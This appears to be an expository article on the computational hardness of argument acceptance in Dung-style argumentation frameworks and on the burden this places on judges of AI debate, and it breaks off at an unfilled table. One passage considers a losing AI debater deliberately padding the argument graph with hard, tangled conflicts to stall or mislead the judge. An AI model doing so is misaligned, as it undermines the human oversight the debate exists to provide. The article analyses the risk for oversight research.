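# The computational complexity of argument acceptance and the burden on judges of AI debate

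## Argument graphs, accepted arguments and the debate judge

An argument graph records a set of arguments and which of them attack which. Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence use these graphs to work out which arguments a person may reasonably accept when arguments conflict. This problem is often hard in the sense used in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. For most of the standard rules of acceptance, every known method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of arguments on the worst graphs.

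This matters for AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. Two systems argue over a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another program, picks the winner. A judge who must weigh everything both sides said may have to solve the hard problem. Showing the judge only part of the exchange avoids this, but then someone else has to make sure it is the right part.

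### Attack and defence

The theory goes back to Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which begins with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising his own. The second replies that the non-recognition is mutual. Each argument undercuts the other, so neither speaker can claim victory. Then the first speaker adds that the other side is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own government's refusal to recognise it. If nobody answers, he has had the last word, and Dung wanted to define mathematically what that means.

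Dung represented each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow from one point to another, leaving out what the arguments are about and why the attacks work. The resulting graph is called an abstract argumentation framework. Dung allowed infinite frameworks, but work on complexity concerns only finite ones.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. An argument may defend itself by attacking its attacker, so after two statements of the quarrel the complaint alone is an admissible set, and so is the reply alone. After the third statement the reply alone is no longer admissible, because the accusation of terrorism attacks it and nothing in the graph attacks the accusation.

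An admissible set is thus a position that somebody could hold without contradiction and without leaving an objection unanswered. That is a weak demand (the empty set always meets it), so Dung added rules that select among positions. The literature calls such a rule a semantics, and the sets it selects extensions. His four are:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
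- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and every graph has exactly one. To find it, accept the arguments that have no attackers, then the arguments those defend, and carry on until nothing changes.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow and stay admissible.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. A conflict-free set S is admissible when S ⊆ F(S) and complete when S = F(S), and the grounded extension is the least set with S = F(S). *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) and *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026) still start from these definitions.

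### Five arguments under four rules

The rules give different results in an invented dispute about a missing parcel. Argument A is that the gate log is right and the staff rota wrong. Argument B is that the rota is right and the log wrong, so A and B attack each other. The other three arguments come from witnesses. Clara gives grounds for distrusting Dov (argument C), Dov gives grounds for distrusting Emil (D), and Emil gives grounds for distrusting Clara (E). So C attacks D, D attacks E, and E attacks C. B also attacks C, because the rota lists Clara as on leave that day.

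Four sets are admissible here: the empty set, {A}, {B} and {B, D}. B defends itself by attacking its only attacker, and it defends D by attacking C. Neither C nor E can belong to an admissible set. For instance, only D can defend C against E, but C attacks D.

| Rule | Extensions | In at least one extension | In every extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | the empty set | none | none |
| Complete | the empty set, {A}, {B, D} | A, B, D | none |
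| Preferred | {A}, {B, D} | A, B, D | none |
| Stable | {B, D} | B, D | B, D |

The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, so the procedure has nothing to start from. {B} is not a complete extension because it defends D but does not contain D. {A} is preferred because A attacks B, which leaves the three witnesses C, D and E in a cycle of attacks where each one's only defender is the one it attacks. {A} is not stable because it does not attack C, D or E.

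Adding one argument can settle which arguments are accepted. Suppose a photograph proves that the gate clock had stopped. It attacks A, and nothing attacks it. The grounded procedure now accepts the photograph, then B, then D, and all four rules agree on that set.

The last two columns of the table correspond to the two standard ways of deciding whether an argument is accepted when there can be several extensions. An argument is credulously accepted if at least one extension contains it, and skeptically accepted if every extension does. Under the preferred rule, A is accepted credulously but not skeptically. The same is true of B, although A and B attack each other, so two credulously accepted arguments need not be acceptable together. An argument can also be skeptically accepted under the preferred rule without belonging to the grounded extension. For example, if A and B both attacked some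 argument X, and X were the only attacker of Y, every preferred extension would contain Y, because each would contain either A or B, and both attack X. The grounded extension would not contain Y, because it contains neither A nor B.

Stable extensions are peculiar in that a graph may have none. The ring of witnesses with A and B removed is such a graph. Dung did not consider this a defect in the graph, and gave the example of a matching problem in which three people form a love triangle, each preferring the next. No stable pairing exists among them, so it is correct for the model to have no stable extension. But Dvořák and Dunne point out an awkward consequence for verdicts in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*. If there are no extensions, every argument trivially belongs to all of them and passes the skeptical test. Some researchers therefore also require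 that at least one extension exist.

Labels give more detail than membership in an extension because they separate rejected arguments from undecided ones. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out, *out* if at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* otherwise. Each complete extension corresponds to exactly one labelling that follows these rules. The labelling for {B, D} puts B and D in and the rest out. The labelling for {A} puts A in and B out, and leaves the three witnesses undecided. The difference may matter to a judge, because rejecting Clara's testimony is a stronger step than declining to rule on it.

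The theory leaves open which rule to use. *ArgRE* (2026), which applies argument graphs to negotiations between software agents over system requirements, uses the grounded extension for caution and preferred extensions for a more liberal reading. In cases like the parcel dispute, the choice of rule determines the verdict, since a judge using the grounded extension accepts nothing and a judge using stable extensions believes the rota. The choice also determines how hard the verdict is to compute.

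### Witnesses, counterexamples and games

Checking that {B, D} is stable is quick, because it only requires confirming that there are no attacks within the set and that the set attacks every argument outside it. Finding a stable set by testing every subset can take far longer, since a graph of n arguments has 2ⁿ subsets. For 100 arguments that is about 10³⁰, and a computer testing a trillion subsets a second would need some 40 billion years to test them all. Better methods skip most of the subsets on most graphs. Complexity theorists want to know whether any method can avoid this exponential growth in running time on every graph.

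Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions. The class P contains those that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. By convention, these problems count as tractable. The convention is coarse, as Dvořák and Dunne acknowledge, since even a running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as tractable. Whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension is a question in P. Each round of the procedure for computing the extension either adds an argument or ends the process, so n arguments need at most about n rounds, and each round only requires looking up attackers.

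The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a checker can verify in polynomial time, however long the witness takes to find. "Does some stable extension contain D?" is one such question, and {B, D} is a witness. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short counterexample that a checker can verify in polynomial time. "Does every stable extension contain A?" is one of these, and {B, D} is a counterexample. A "yes" to such a question is much harder to demonstrate, because it requires showing that none of the subsets is a counterexample.

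With preferred extensions, even a counterexample may be hard to check. Suppose someone offers {A} as proof that D is not in every preferred extension. {A} is admissible and lacks D, but the checker must also confirm that no larger admissible set contains {A}, which takes another search. Dung proved that every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension. It follows that D belongs to every preferred extension exactly when, for every admissible set S, there is an admissible set T that includes S and contains D. In the parcel dispute, this condition fails for S = {A}.

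The class Π₂ᵖ consists of questions of the form "for all … there exists …", with a quick check at the end. Reversing the order to "there exists … such that for all …" gives the class Σ₂ᵖ. One question in Σ₂ᵖ is whether certain variables in a logical formula can be set so that the formula is true however the others are set. Π₂ᵖ and Σ₂ᵖ form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form the first level, and each further alternation between "for all" and "there exists" adds another.

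These phrases can be read as moves in a game. "There exists" is a move by the player who wants the answer to be yes, and "for all" is a move by an opponent who wants it to be no. An NP question is a game with one move, after which a referee checks the result. A Σ₂ᵖ question has two moves, a claim and a reply. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One problem in PSPACE is whether a player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. A proof of "yes" in such a game would be a strategy that answers everything the opponent might try, and it may be exponentially long when written out in full.

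P lies inside both NP and coNP, both of those lie inside the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, not even P and PSPACE. Most theorists believe that P is smaller than NP and that each level of the hierarchy is harder than the one below. The hardness results for argumentation matter in practice only if these beliefs are correct.

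Those results rest on reductions. A reduction is a fast translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Any method for the second problem then also solves the first, so the second is at least as hard. A programmer can translate argument graphs into logical formulas and solve them with existing software. Translating formulas into argument graphs shows that a fast method for the graphs would also give a fast method for the formulas, and nobody has found one.

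A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness for other classes are defined the same way. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given formula true. Credulous acceptance under the stable and preferred rules is also NP-complete, by a translation from satisfiability. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases in an infinite family of graphs, so it does not show how hard any particular graph is. The parcel dispute, for example, is easy under every rule.

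### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game that later work on AI debate builds on. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and training rewards each system for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters. The hope is that a person who could never have found the answer, or spotted the flaw in a wrong one, can still tell who is right once an equally strong opponent has pointed out the flaw. This requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question in any given setting. To save human time, they also suggest training a model to predict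 the human's verdict and letting it judge most debates. In their theoretical analysis, they replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and prove that optimal debaters can then settle any question in PSPACE.

In this definition, the judge receives a transcript and an instruction in ordinary language, with no argument graph and no request to compute an extension. To connect debate with argument graphs, we have to treat each statement as an argument and each objection as an attack, then ask whether the opening answer is acceptable under a chosen rule. This is a natural way to model debate, but it means "the burden on the judge" could refer to any of three largely unrelated burdens.

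### Three costs in one word

One is the work of computing acceptance in a given graph. Every argument and attack is already known and undisputed, and the task is to find which arguments are accepted. The NP-completeness of credulous acceptance concerns only this work. The judge can give the task to a program because it requires no understanding of what the arguments are about, though the program may fail too if the graph is large and its cycles are tangled.

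The grounded extension is easy to compute relative to the number of arguments, which the theory assumes have already been supplied. In a debate, the natural graph to use is the debate tree, which contains all the possible statements and replies that could follow from an opening claim. If every statement allows three replies and the debate runs for twenty replies, the last round alone has 3²⁰ possible positions, or about 3.5 billion. A tree has no cycles, and Dung proved that all four rules give the same single extension on a finite graph without cycles, so no hard search is needed. But the judge still could not read the tree in a lifetime. Irving and colleagues likewise observe that the reason for the right answer is the entire tree, which is too large to show to a human.

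Dung also considered arguments built from a logic program (a set of if-then rules) and showed that for some programs no algorithm can reliably tell what is an argument and what isn't. In general, then, no algorithm can compute acceptance for such programs, however slow it is allowed to be.

The judge must also decide whether each statement and each attack is sound. An arrow in a graph stands for a decision that somebody has already made. In Dung's quarrel, the last argument wins only if the other government really is a terrorist one and if that really excuses the refusal to recognise it, and graph theory doesn't help with either point. Dung divided an argumentation system into a unit that generates the arguments and attacks and a unit that determines which arguments are acceptable. Everything a human judge would recognise as judging happens in the first unit. Dung could write the second as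 a program of two lines: an argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and defeated if some acceptable argument attacks it.

When arguments are built from formal rules, the difficulty of checking single steps can add to the difficulty of evaluating the whole. Dvořák and Dunne compare systems that differ in how hard it is to check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In logic programs without variables, this check is in P, and acceptance is no harder than for bare graphs. In default logic, a formalism for rules that allow exceptions, the check is coNP-complete. Credulous acceptance under the preferred rule then rises from NP to Σ₂ᵖ, and skeptical acceptance rises from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to the third.

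Deciding whether one statement in ordinary language rebuts another, such as two remarks about monetary policy, has no known complexity class and probably doesn't have one. For a human judge, the relevant measurements are how long each judgement takes and how often it is wrong.

A debater can also split one difficult claim into fifty small ones. Each is easier to judge, but the judge then has fifty arguments to consider instead of one, with as many as 2,500 possible attacks among them.

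## The case that judging a whole argument graph is intractable

Suppose the judge has worked through all fifty of those small claims, and nobody now disputes any argument or attack. The judge still has to work out which arguments to accept. Dvořák and Dunne explain why this may be hopeless on large graphs, starting with a comparison to sorting a list of numbers. One way to sort is to try every possible order until the right one turns up, which no computer could finish for a list of 100. Better methods compare and merge, and they sort the same list in seconds even on a very slow machine. For many important problems about argument graphs, even the best known methods are probably impractical in the worst case, like trying every order.

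Faster hardware would not help much. A method that tests every subset takes twice as long for each argument added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more arguments in the same time.

A fast method might still exist, but it would also solve every problem in NP quickly, because logical formulas can be translated into argument graphs. Those problems include route-planning and scheduling problems for which people have sought fast methods and found none.

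### From a formula to a graph

The translation starts from a formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true when every clause contains at least one true literal. Dvořák and Dunne's example has four variables and three clauses:

(y₁ or y₂ or y₃) and (not y₂ or not y₃ or not y₄) and (not y₁ or not y₂ or y₄)

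What they call the standard translation produces the following arguments:

- φ, which stands for the claim that the whole formula is true.
- c₁, c₂ and c₃, one for each clause, which stand for the objection that the clause is false.
- y₁ and ¬y₁, and a similar pair for each other variable, which stand for the claims that the variable is true and that it is false.

Every clause argument attacks φ, because the formula is false if any clause is false. Every literal attacks the arguments for the clauses that contain it, because a clause is true if any of its literals is true. The two literals of a variable attack each other, because the variable cannot be both true and false.

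| Attackers | Target | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| c₁, c₂, c₃ | φ | 3 |
| y₁, y₂, y₃ | c₁ | 3 |
| ¬y₂, ¬y₃, ¬y₄ | c₂ | 3 |
| ¬y₁, ¬y₂, y₄ | c₃ | 3 |
| The two literals of each variable | Each other | 8 |

The graph has 12 arguments and 20 attacks. Setting y₂ to false and the other three variables to true satisfies the formula. The matching set of arguments is {φ, y₁, ¬y₂, y₃, y₄}. It contains no clause argument and only one literal from each pair, so none of its members attack each other. It also attacks every argument outside it, because y₁ attacks c₁, ¬y₂ attacks c₂ and c₃, and each chosen literal attacks its negation. The set is therefore a stable extension.

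We can also turn extensions back into assignments. A stable extension that contains φ cannot contain a clause argument, so it must attack all three, and only literals attack clause arguments. It contains exactly one literal from each pair, because the only argument that attacks ¬y₁ is y₁, and vice versa. Those literals give an assignment that makes every clause true.

An assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula produces a stable extension without φ. For example, if y₁, y₂ and y₃ are false and y₄ is true, none of the chosen literals attacks c₁, so the extension includes c₁, which excludes φ. The full extension is {¬y₁, ¬y₂, ¬y₃, y₄, c₁}. The 16 possible assignments give 16 stable extensions, and ten of them contain φ. Credulous acceptance requires only one such extension, and there would be none if the formula were unsatisfiable.

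The translation works for complete and preferred extensions too. An admissible set containing φ must include literals that attack all three clause arguments and do not contradict each other, and any such set of literals extends to a satisfying assignment. In this example, {φ, y₁, ¬y₂} is already admissible.

Sixteen assignments are easy to check by hand, but a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has about 10³⁰, and its graph has only 601 arguments. Translating the formula into the graph takes almost no time, so deciding credulous acceptance is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Credulous acceptance is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a judge can quickly check a proposed stable or admissible set, so it is NP-complete.

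The NP-hardness results for stable and preferred extensions go back to Dimopoulos and Torres (1993), in *Graph Theoretical Structures in Logic Programs and Default Theories*, which appeared as a journal article in 1996. They worked with logic programs and used different names for admissible sets and stable extensions. Their construction adds an argument that attacks every literal and places it in a ring of three arguments, each attacking the next, like the three witnesses in the parcel dispute. The only defense against it is to accept the argument corresponding to φ, so defending any argument in the graph requires satisfying the formula. Even deciding whether a graph has any admissible set besides the empty one is therefore NP-complete. A judge who suspects that every position in a dispute is indefensible may have no quick way to confirm it.

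### From "some extension" to "every extension"

Adding one more argument to the construction gives a proof about skeptical acceptance. The new argument, ¬φ, stands for the claim that the formula is false. It attacks nothing, and only φ attacks it. A stable extension that contains φ cannot contain ¬φ, and one that leaves out φ must contain ¬φ, because a stable extension attacks every argument it leaves out. So ¬φ belongs to every stable extension exactly when no stable extension contains φ, which is when the formula is unsatisfiable.

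In the worked example, ¬φ belongs to only six of the 16 stable extensions, so it fails the skeptical test. It would pass only if all 16 assignments made φ false. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so skeptical acceptance under the stable rule is coNP-hard. The problem is also in coNP, so it is coNP-complete.

Dunne and Bench-Capon (2002), in *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems*, point out that Dimopoulos and Torres did not state this result and that it does not follow directly from what they proved. Proving it requires minor changes to the attacks in their graph, so that the troublesome extra argument, whose role ¬φ plays here, has one attacker and attacks nothing.

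The change from "some" to "every" matters to a judge who has help. A helper who has done the search can show that an argument is credulously accepted by giving the judge a suitable set, which the judge can check quickly. No known kind of evidence for skeptical acceptance is always both short and quick to check. If such evidence existed for every graph, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

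The difficulty remains when two opponents dispute the argument. Dunne and Bench-Capon discuss games in which a defender puts forward an argument, a challenger attacks it, and the two take turns until one has no legal move. The record of the game then serves as proof of the result. When an argument is credulously accepted, the defender can always win with a record about as short as the smallest admissible set that contains it. When it is not, the challenger may need exponentially many moves to prove that, at least in the game they cite. The record could therefore be far too long for a judge to read, even if reading it were the judge's only task.

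### Formulas with two players

Skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule is harder still. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved this with formulas whose variables fall into two groups, Y and Z. The question is whether, for every setting of Y, some setting of Z makes the formula true. This is the standard complete problem for Π₂ᵖ, and it resembles a short game in which an opponent sets Y and a defender of the formula replies by setting Z.

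Dvořák and Dunne give a simpler version of the proof. They begin with the standard translation and add ¬φ, with φ attacking it as before. This time ¬φ also attacks itself and every literal of the Z variables, but it leaves the Y literals alone. The proof then goes as follows:

1. No extension can contain ¬φ, because it attacks itself. Its attacks still need an answer.
2. φ is the only other argument that attacks ¬φ, so a Z literal can belong to an admissible set only if φ does too.
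3. φ can belong to an admissible set only if literals in the set attack every clause argument.
4. The Y literals need no help. Picking one from each pair always gives an admissible set.

So the opponent can choose any setting of Y, and the corresponding literals form a defensible position. If some setting of Z completes a satisfying assignment, that position can be extended to include the matching Z literals and φ. If no setting of Z does, φ cannot be added, and some preferred extension lacks it. φ therefore belongs to every preferred extension exactly when the defender can answer every setting of Y with a setting of Z that completes a satisfying assignment.

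Suppose that, in the earlier three-clause example, the opponent sets y₁ and y₂ and the defender sets y₃ and y₄. The graph now has 13 arguments and 26 attacks.

| Opponent's choice | Replies that satisfy the formula |
|---|---|
| y₁ true, y₂ true | y₃ false, y₄ true |
| y₁ true, y₂ false | any |
| y₁ false, y₂ true | any except both true |
| y₁ false, y₂ false | y₃ true, y₄ either way |

The defender always has a reply, so every preferred extension contains φ. This changes if the first clause becomes "not y₁ or not y₂ or y₃". If the opponent then makes y₁ and y₂ true, the first clause requires y₃ to be true, the third requires y₄ to be true, and the second forbids y₃ and y₄ from both being true, so the defender has no reply. The set {y₁, y₂} is now a preferred extension, and φ is no longer skeptically accepted. It is still credulously accepted, because the formula is true under other choices,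 such as making only y₄ true.

The counterexample {y₁, y₂} is small, but the judge must rule out every reply to check it. Trying them all takes four tests here, and 2ᵏ tests if the defender controls k variables. To confirm that φ is in every preferred extension, the judge must search for a reply to each of the opponent's choices.

Dunne and Bench-Capon's original proof is more elaborate. Their definition of a graph does not allow an argument to attack itself, so they used a ring of three arguments where Dvořák and Dunne have ¬φ. Their main aim was to determine how hard it is to decide whether every preferred extension of a graph is stable. They showed that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and the result about skeptical acceptance followed as a corollary. Checking that the two rules select the same extensions, to avoid having to choose between them, is therefore just as hard as deciding skeptical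 acceptance.

They also expected that any dialogue game that correctly settles skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule would, in general, produce exponentially long records, whether the defender or the challenger wins. They based this on the complexity classes involved and did not prove it. If they are right, a complete record of the dispute would often be useless to a judge, even if both sides played perfectly.

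### Searching for a set and checking that it is maximal

Two more rules help show where the difficulty comes from. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension, and each graph has exactly one. In the parcel dispute it is empty, because the preferred extensions {A} and {B, D} share no arguments. An admissible set covers the arguments it contains or attacks, and it is a semi-stable extension if no other admissible set covers all of those arguments and more. The parcel dispute has one semi-stable extension, {B, D}, which covers all five arguments, while {A} covers only A and B.

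| Rule | Is the argument in some extension? | Is it in every extension? | Is a proposed set an extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete | in L |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | in L |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Ideal | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

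L contains the problems in P that can be solved with very little working memory, such as enough to keep track of two arguments at a time while looking for attacks. P-complete problems are among the hardest in P, and complexity theorists doubt that using many processors in parallel could speed them up much. Θ₂ᵖ lies between the first and second levels of the polynomial hierarchy. It contains the problems a fast algorithm could solve if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once.

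These classifications come from a survey by Dvořák and Dunne, which credits several groups. Dimopoulos and Torres proved the hardness results for the stable and preferred rules, except for skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule, which Dunne and Bench-Capon proved. Coste-Marquis and colleagues classified the complete rule in 2005. For the semi-stable rule, the second-level results on acceptance appear in Dvořák and Woltran's *Complexity of Semi-Stable and Stage Semantics in Argumentation Frameworks* (2010), and the survey also credits Caminada and colleagues. Dvořák and Woltran proved that the grounded rule is P-hard in *On the Intertranslatability of Argumentation Semantics* (2011). *Methods for solving reasoning problems in abstract argumentation* (Charwat, Dvořák and colleagues, 2015) gives the same classifications for every rule here except the ideal one, which it omits.

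The ideal row, which Dvořák and Dunne credit to a 2009 paper by Dunne, needs a qualification. Dunne's earlier report, *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics I*, supported the hardness of ideal acceptance with randomized reductions, which are translations that give the right answer with probability close to 1. He called this strong evidence. The same report proves outright that it is coNP-complete to check whether a set is admissible and lies inside every preferred extension. This check does not cover whether the set is the largest such set.

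Most of the table follows from a procedure of guessing a set, checking that it is an extension, and seeing whether it contains the argument. The procedure can be slow because there may be exponentially many sets to try, or because checking even one set may be hard. Under the stable rule, checking is easy, so the difficulty comes only from the number of sets. Under the preferred rule, checking that a set is maximal may take a second search. Skeptical acceptance under this rule combines both difficulties, which puts it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

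Credulous acceptance under the preferred rule avoids the second difficulty. Every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension, so a judge only has to find an admissible set containing the argument, without checking that it is maximal. The semi-stable rule has no such shortcut. In the parcel dispute, {A} is admissible, so A belongs to a preferred extension, but A belongs to no semi-stable extension because {B, D} covers more of the graph. To accept an argument under this rule, a judge has to find an admissible set containing it and then check that no other admissible set covers more of the graph.

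The grounded rule has neither difficulty, because the procedure builds a single set and never has to undo a step. Skeptical acceptance under the complete rule is also easy. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, so an argument is in every complete extension exactly when it is in the grounded one.

The ideal rule and skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule are both cautious ways to accept arguments. Dunne was surprised to find that, on the usual assumptions, computing the whole ideal extension is easier than deciding whether a single argument belongs to every preferred extension. The algorithm first checks which arguments are credulously accepted, and an NP solver can run all these checks in parallel. It keeps the credulously accepted arguments that no other credulously accepted argument attacks, then repeatedly removes any that the rest cannot defend. A cautious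 judge can therefore save some work by using the ideal rule, though the problem remains hard.

### The side that contradicts itself

The standard translation looks like a debate in which one side asserts φ, the other raises the clause arguments as objections, and the first side answers them with literals. The literal y₁ answers c₁ and ¬y₁ answers c₃, so both belong to the side defending φ, even though they attack each other. The same is true of every other variable in the example.

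This conflict within one side makes the graph hard, because the chosen answers must be consistent with each other and together meet every objection. Without the attacks between the literals, nothing would attack any literal, so the grounded procedure would accept them all, reject the clause arguments and accept φ, regardless of the formula.

A lesson about debates seems to follow from this, though Dvořák and Dunne do not draw it. Lawyers sometimes argue in the alternative, saying that the client was not at the scene and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence. A judge who receives many such alternatives must work out whether any consistent selection of them answers the whole case. If the rules made the defending side commit to one selection at the start, the judge would only have to check it, and some of the hardness would fall on the debater, who would have to find the selection.

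In the two-player construction, the opponent chooses the Y literals against φ, but these literals can also answer clause arguments in φ's favour, so they do not belong wholly to either side. Ordinary debates need not have this structure, and the hardness disappears on some classes of graph.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

A hardness result describes how a method's worst-case running time grows with the number of arguments, where the worst case is the graph of each size on which the method is slowest. If P and NP differ, no method for deciding credulous acceptance runs in time polynomial in the number of arguments on every graph. The proof shows only that some graphs built from logical formulas are slow to evaluate, so most graphs may still be quick.

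The second-level results depend on the further assumption that NP and coNP differ. This could be false even if P and NP differ, and the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to NP. Skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule would still be intractable, but no harder in this sense than credulous acceptance.

These results also don't show how hard a graph of fixed size is to judge. Thirty arguments have 2³⁰, or about a billion, subsets. A computer testing a million subsets a second would finish in 18 minutes, while a person testing one a second without sleep would take 34 years. Even the fifty claims at the start of this section have only about 10¹⁵ subsets, which a machine testing a trillion a second could search in under 20 minutes. So a graph can be far beyond an unaided person and still be easy for a computer. Complexity theory does not distinguish between the two because it measures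 how the number of steps grows with the size of the graph, not how long each step takes.

People need not test every subset either. The worked example has 4,096 subsets, but anyone who notices the paired literals can check the 16 assignments in a few minutes. Programs use the same kind of structure in much larger problems. Charwat and colleagues describe how to translate the search for an admissible set into a logical formula and give that formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments. These solvers are often fast on large formulas that arise in practice, although they too can take exponential time.

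For skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule, one formula without "for all" and "there exists" is not enough, so some systems call a solver repeatedly. One of them, CEGARTIX, finds an admissible set that lacks the argument in question and enlarges it as far as possible without adding the argument. It then checks whether the set can grow if the argument is allowed. If not, the set is a preferred extension without the argument, and the answer is no. If the set can grow, every preferred extension that includes it must contain the argument, so CEGARTIX rules out that set and all its subsets and looks for another admissible set without the argument. When none are left, the answer is yes.

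The number of calls depends on how many preferred extensions the graph has. A graph with three or four rival positions may need only a few. In the two-player construction, each setting of the opponent's variables belongs to a different preferred extension, so k variables give at least 2ᵏ extensions. Dvořák and Dunne warn that methods that work reasonably well on NP and coNP problems may do worse at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and say the first international competition for argumentation solvers showed such a difference.

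A program of this kind can do part of the judge's work. *SAT based Algorithms for Computing the Set of Acceptable Arguments* describes a tool for intelligence analysts weighing competing hypotheses, each of which is a preferred extension. Knowing which arguments belong to every extension, or to none, helps the analysts decide which arguments to examine more closely, but they still have to judge whether those arguments are any good.

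One reason to worry about worst cases in debate is that a losing debater gains if the judge reaches the wrong verdict or cannot reach one. Most people who build argument graphs don't want to make them hard, but such a debater could deliberately add arguments with tangled conflicts, and might in principle copy the structure of a hard formula. Neither the reductions nor the solvers' results show how often this would work. Every added argument would also have to look plausible to the judge, which the theory assumes, just as it assumes the graph is complete before anyone evaluates it.

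## Whether the verdict of an unfinished debate could still change

Real debates often stop before the argument graph is complete, because time runs out or the judge has heard enough. Computing the accepted arguments at that moment shows which side is ahead. Determining whether further arguments could reverse the result is a separate problem that is often harder.

To study whether a debate's verdict could still change, researchers use incomplete argument graphs, in which some arguments and attacks are certain and others may or may not be present. If an argument is absent, so are all attacks to and from it. Deciding whether each uncertain item is present gives an ordinary argument graph, called a completion. Ten uncertain attacks between certain arguments give 1,024 completions, and thirty give about a billion.

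*Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2021) describes several sources of uncertainty. People leave premises unstated, so listeners who fill the gaps differently draw different graphs. Whether an attack succeeds may depend on which of two values matters more. If several people draw graphs of the same dispute, the items they all include can count as certain and the rest as uncertain. In a debate that stops early, the uncertain items would be replies that nobody has made yet and objections whose force nobody has settled.

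An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in every completion. Both definitions can use either credulous or skeptical acceptance. If an argument is not possibly accepted under credulous acceptance, no way of settling the open items will get it accepted, whereas one that is necessarily accepted under skeptical acceptance will stay accepted however they are settled.

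Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2024), in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, call an argument stable if it has the same status in every completion. This sense of "stable" is unrelated to stable extensions. If the argument isn't stable, the judge needs to know which uncertain items are worth investigating. An uncertain item is relevant if, for some way of settling all the others, the argument's status depends on it. If an argument's status differs between two completions, we can turn one completion into the other by changing one item at a time, and any item whose change alters the status is relevant. So an argument is stable exactly when no uncertain item is relevant to it.

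This analysis of stability assumes a complete list of the arguments that might still be made. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) makes the assumption explicit by drawing all future arguments from a fixed, finite set. Debates in ordinary language have no such list. If there is no limit on what new arguments can be made, no accepted argument is stable, because the next speaker might raise an objection that nobody can answer. A judge can therefore call a verdict stable only relative to a list of possible replies.

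### Two unsettled attacks

In the parcel dispute, the gate log (A) and the staff rota (B) attack each other, B attacks Clara's testimony (C), and the witnesses form a ring in which C attacks D, D attacks E, and E attacks C. Suppose nobody knows whether the photograph of the stopped gate clock (P) dates from the day of the delivery, so P's attack on A is uncertain. Clara's statement is ambiguous and may contradict the gate log, so C's attack on A is also uncertain. The judge wants to know whether to believe the rota.

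| P attacks A? | C attacks A? | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | {P, B, D} | {P, B, D} | {P, B, D} |
| Yes | No | {P, B, D} | {P, B, D} | {P, B, D} |
| No | Yes | {P} | {P, B, D} | {P, B, D} |
| No | No | {P} | {P, A} and {P, B, D} | {P, B, D} |

Under the grounded rule, the outcome depends on the photograph and not on Clara's ambiguity, even though she may be attacking B's only attacker. The grounded procedure never accepts C, because it never rejects both of C's attackers, so C cannot help B. The judge should find out when the photograph was taken and does not need to resolve the ambiguity.

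A judge who wants B to be in every preferred extension has to consider both attacks. If C attacks A, then A needs a defender against C. Only B and E could defend it, but A attacks B, and E cannot be defended against D. A is therefore in no preferred extension, and B is in all of them. Confirming either attack would settle whether B is in every preferred extension, but if the judge ruled one out, they would still have to investigate the other. Under the stable rule, B belongs to every extension in all four completions, so the judge doesn't need to investigate either attack.

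### The cost of an extra quantifier

The table below compares the complexity of these questions with that of ordinary acceptance. Each problem is complete for the class shown. The results for completions come from Baumeister and colleagues, and those for relevance come from Odekerken and colleagues.

| Rule and kind of acceptance | Accepted in a known graph? | Accepted in some completion? | Accepted in every completion? | Is an uncertain item relevant? |
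|---|---|---|---|---|
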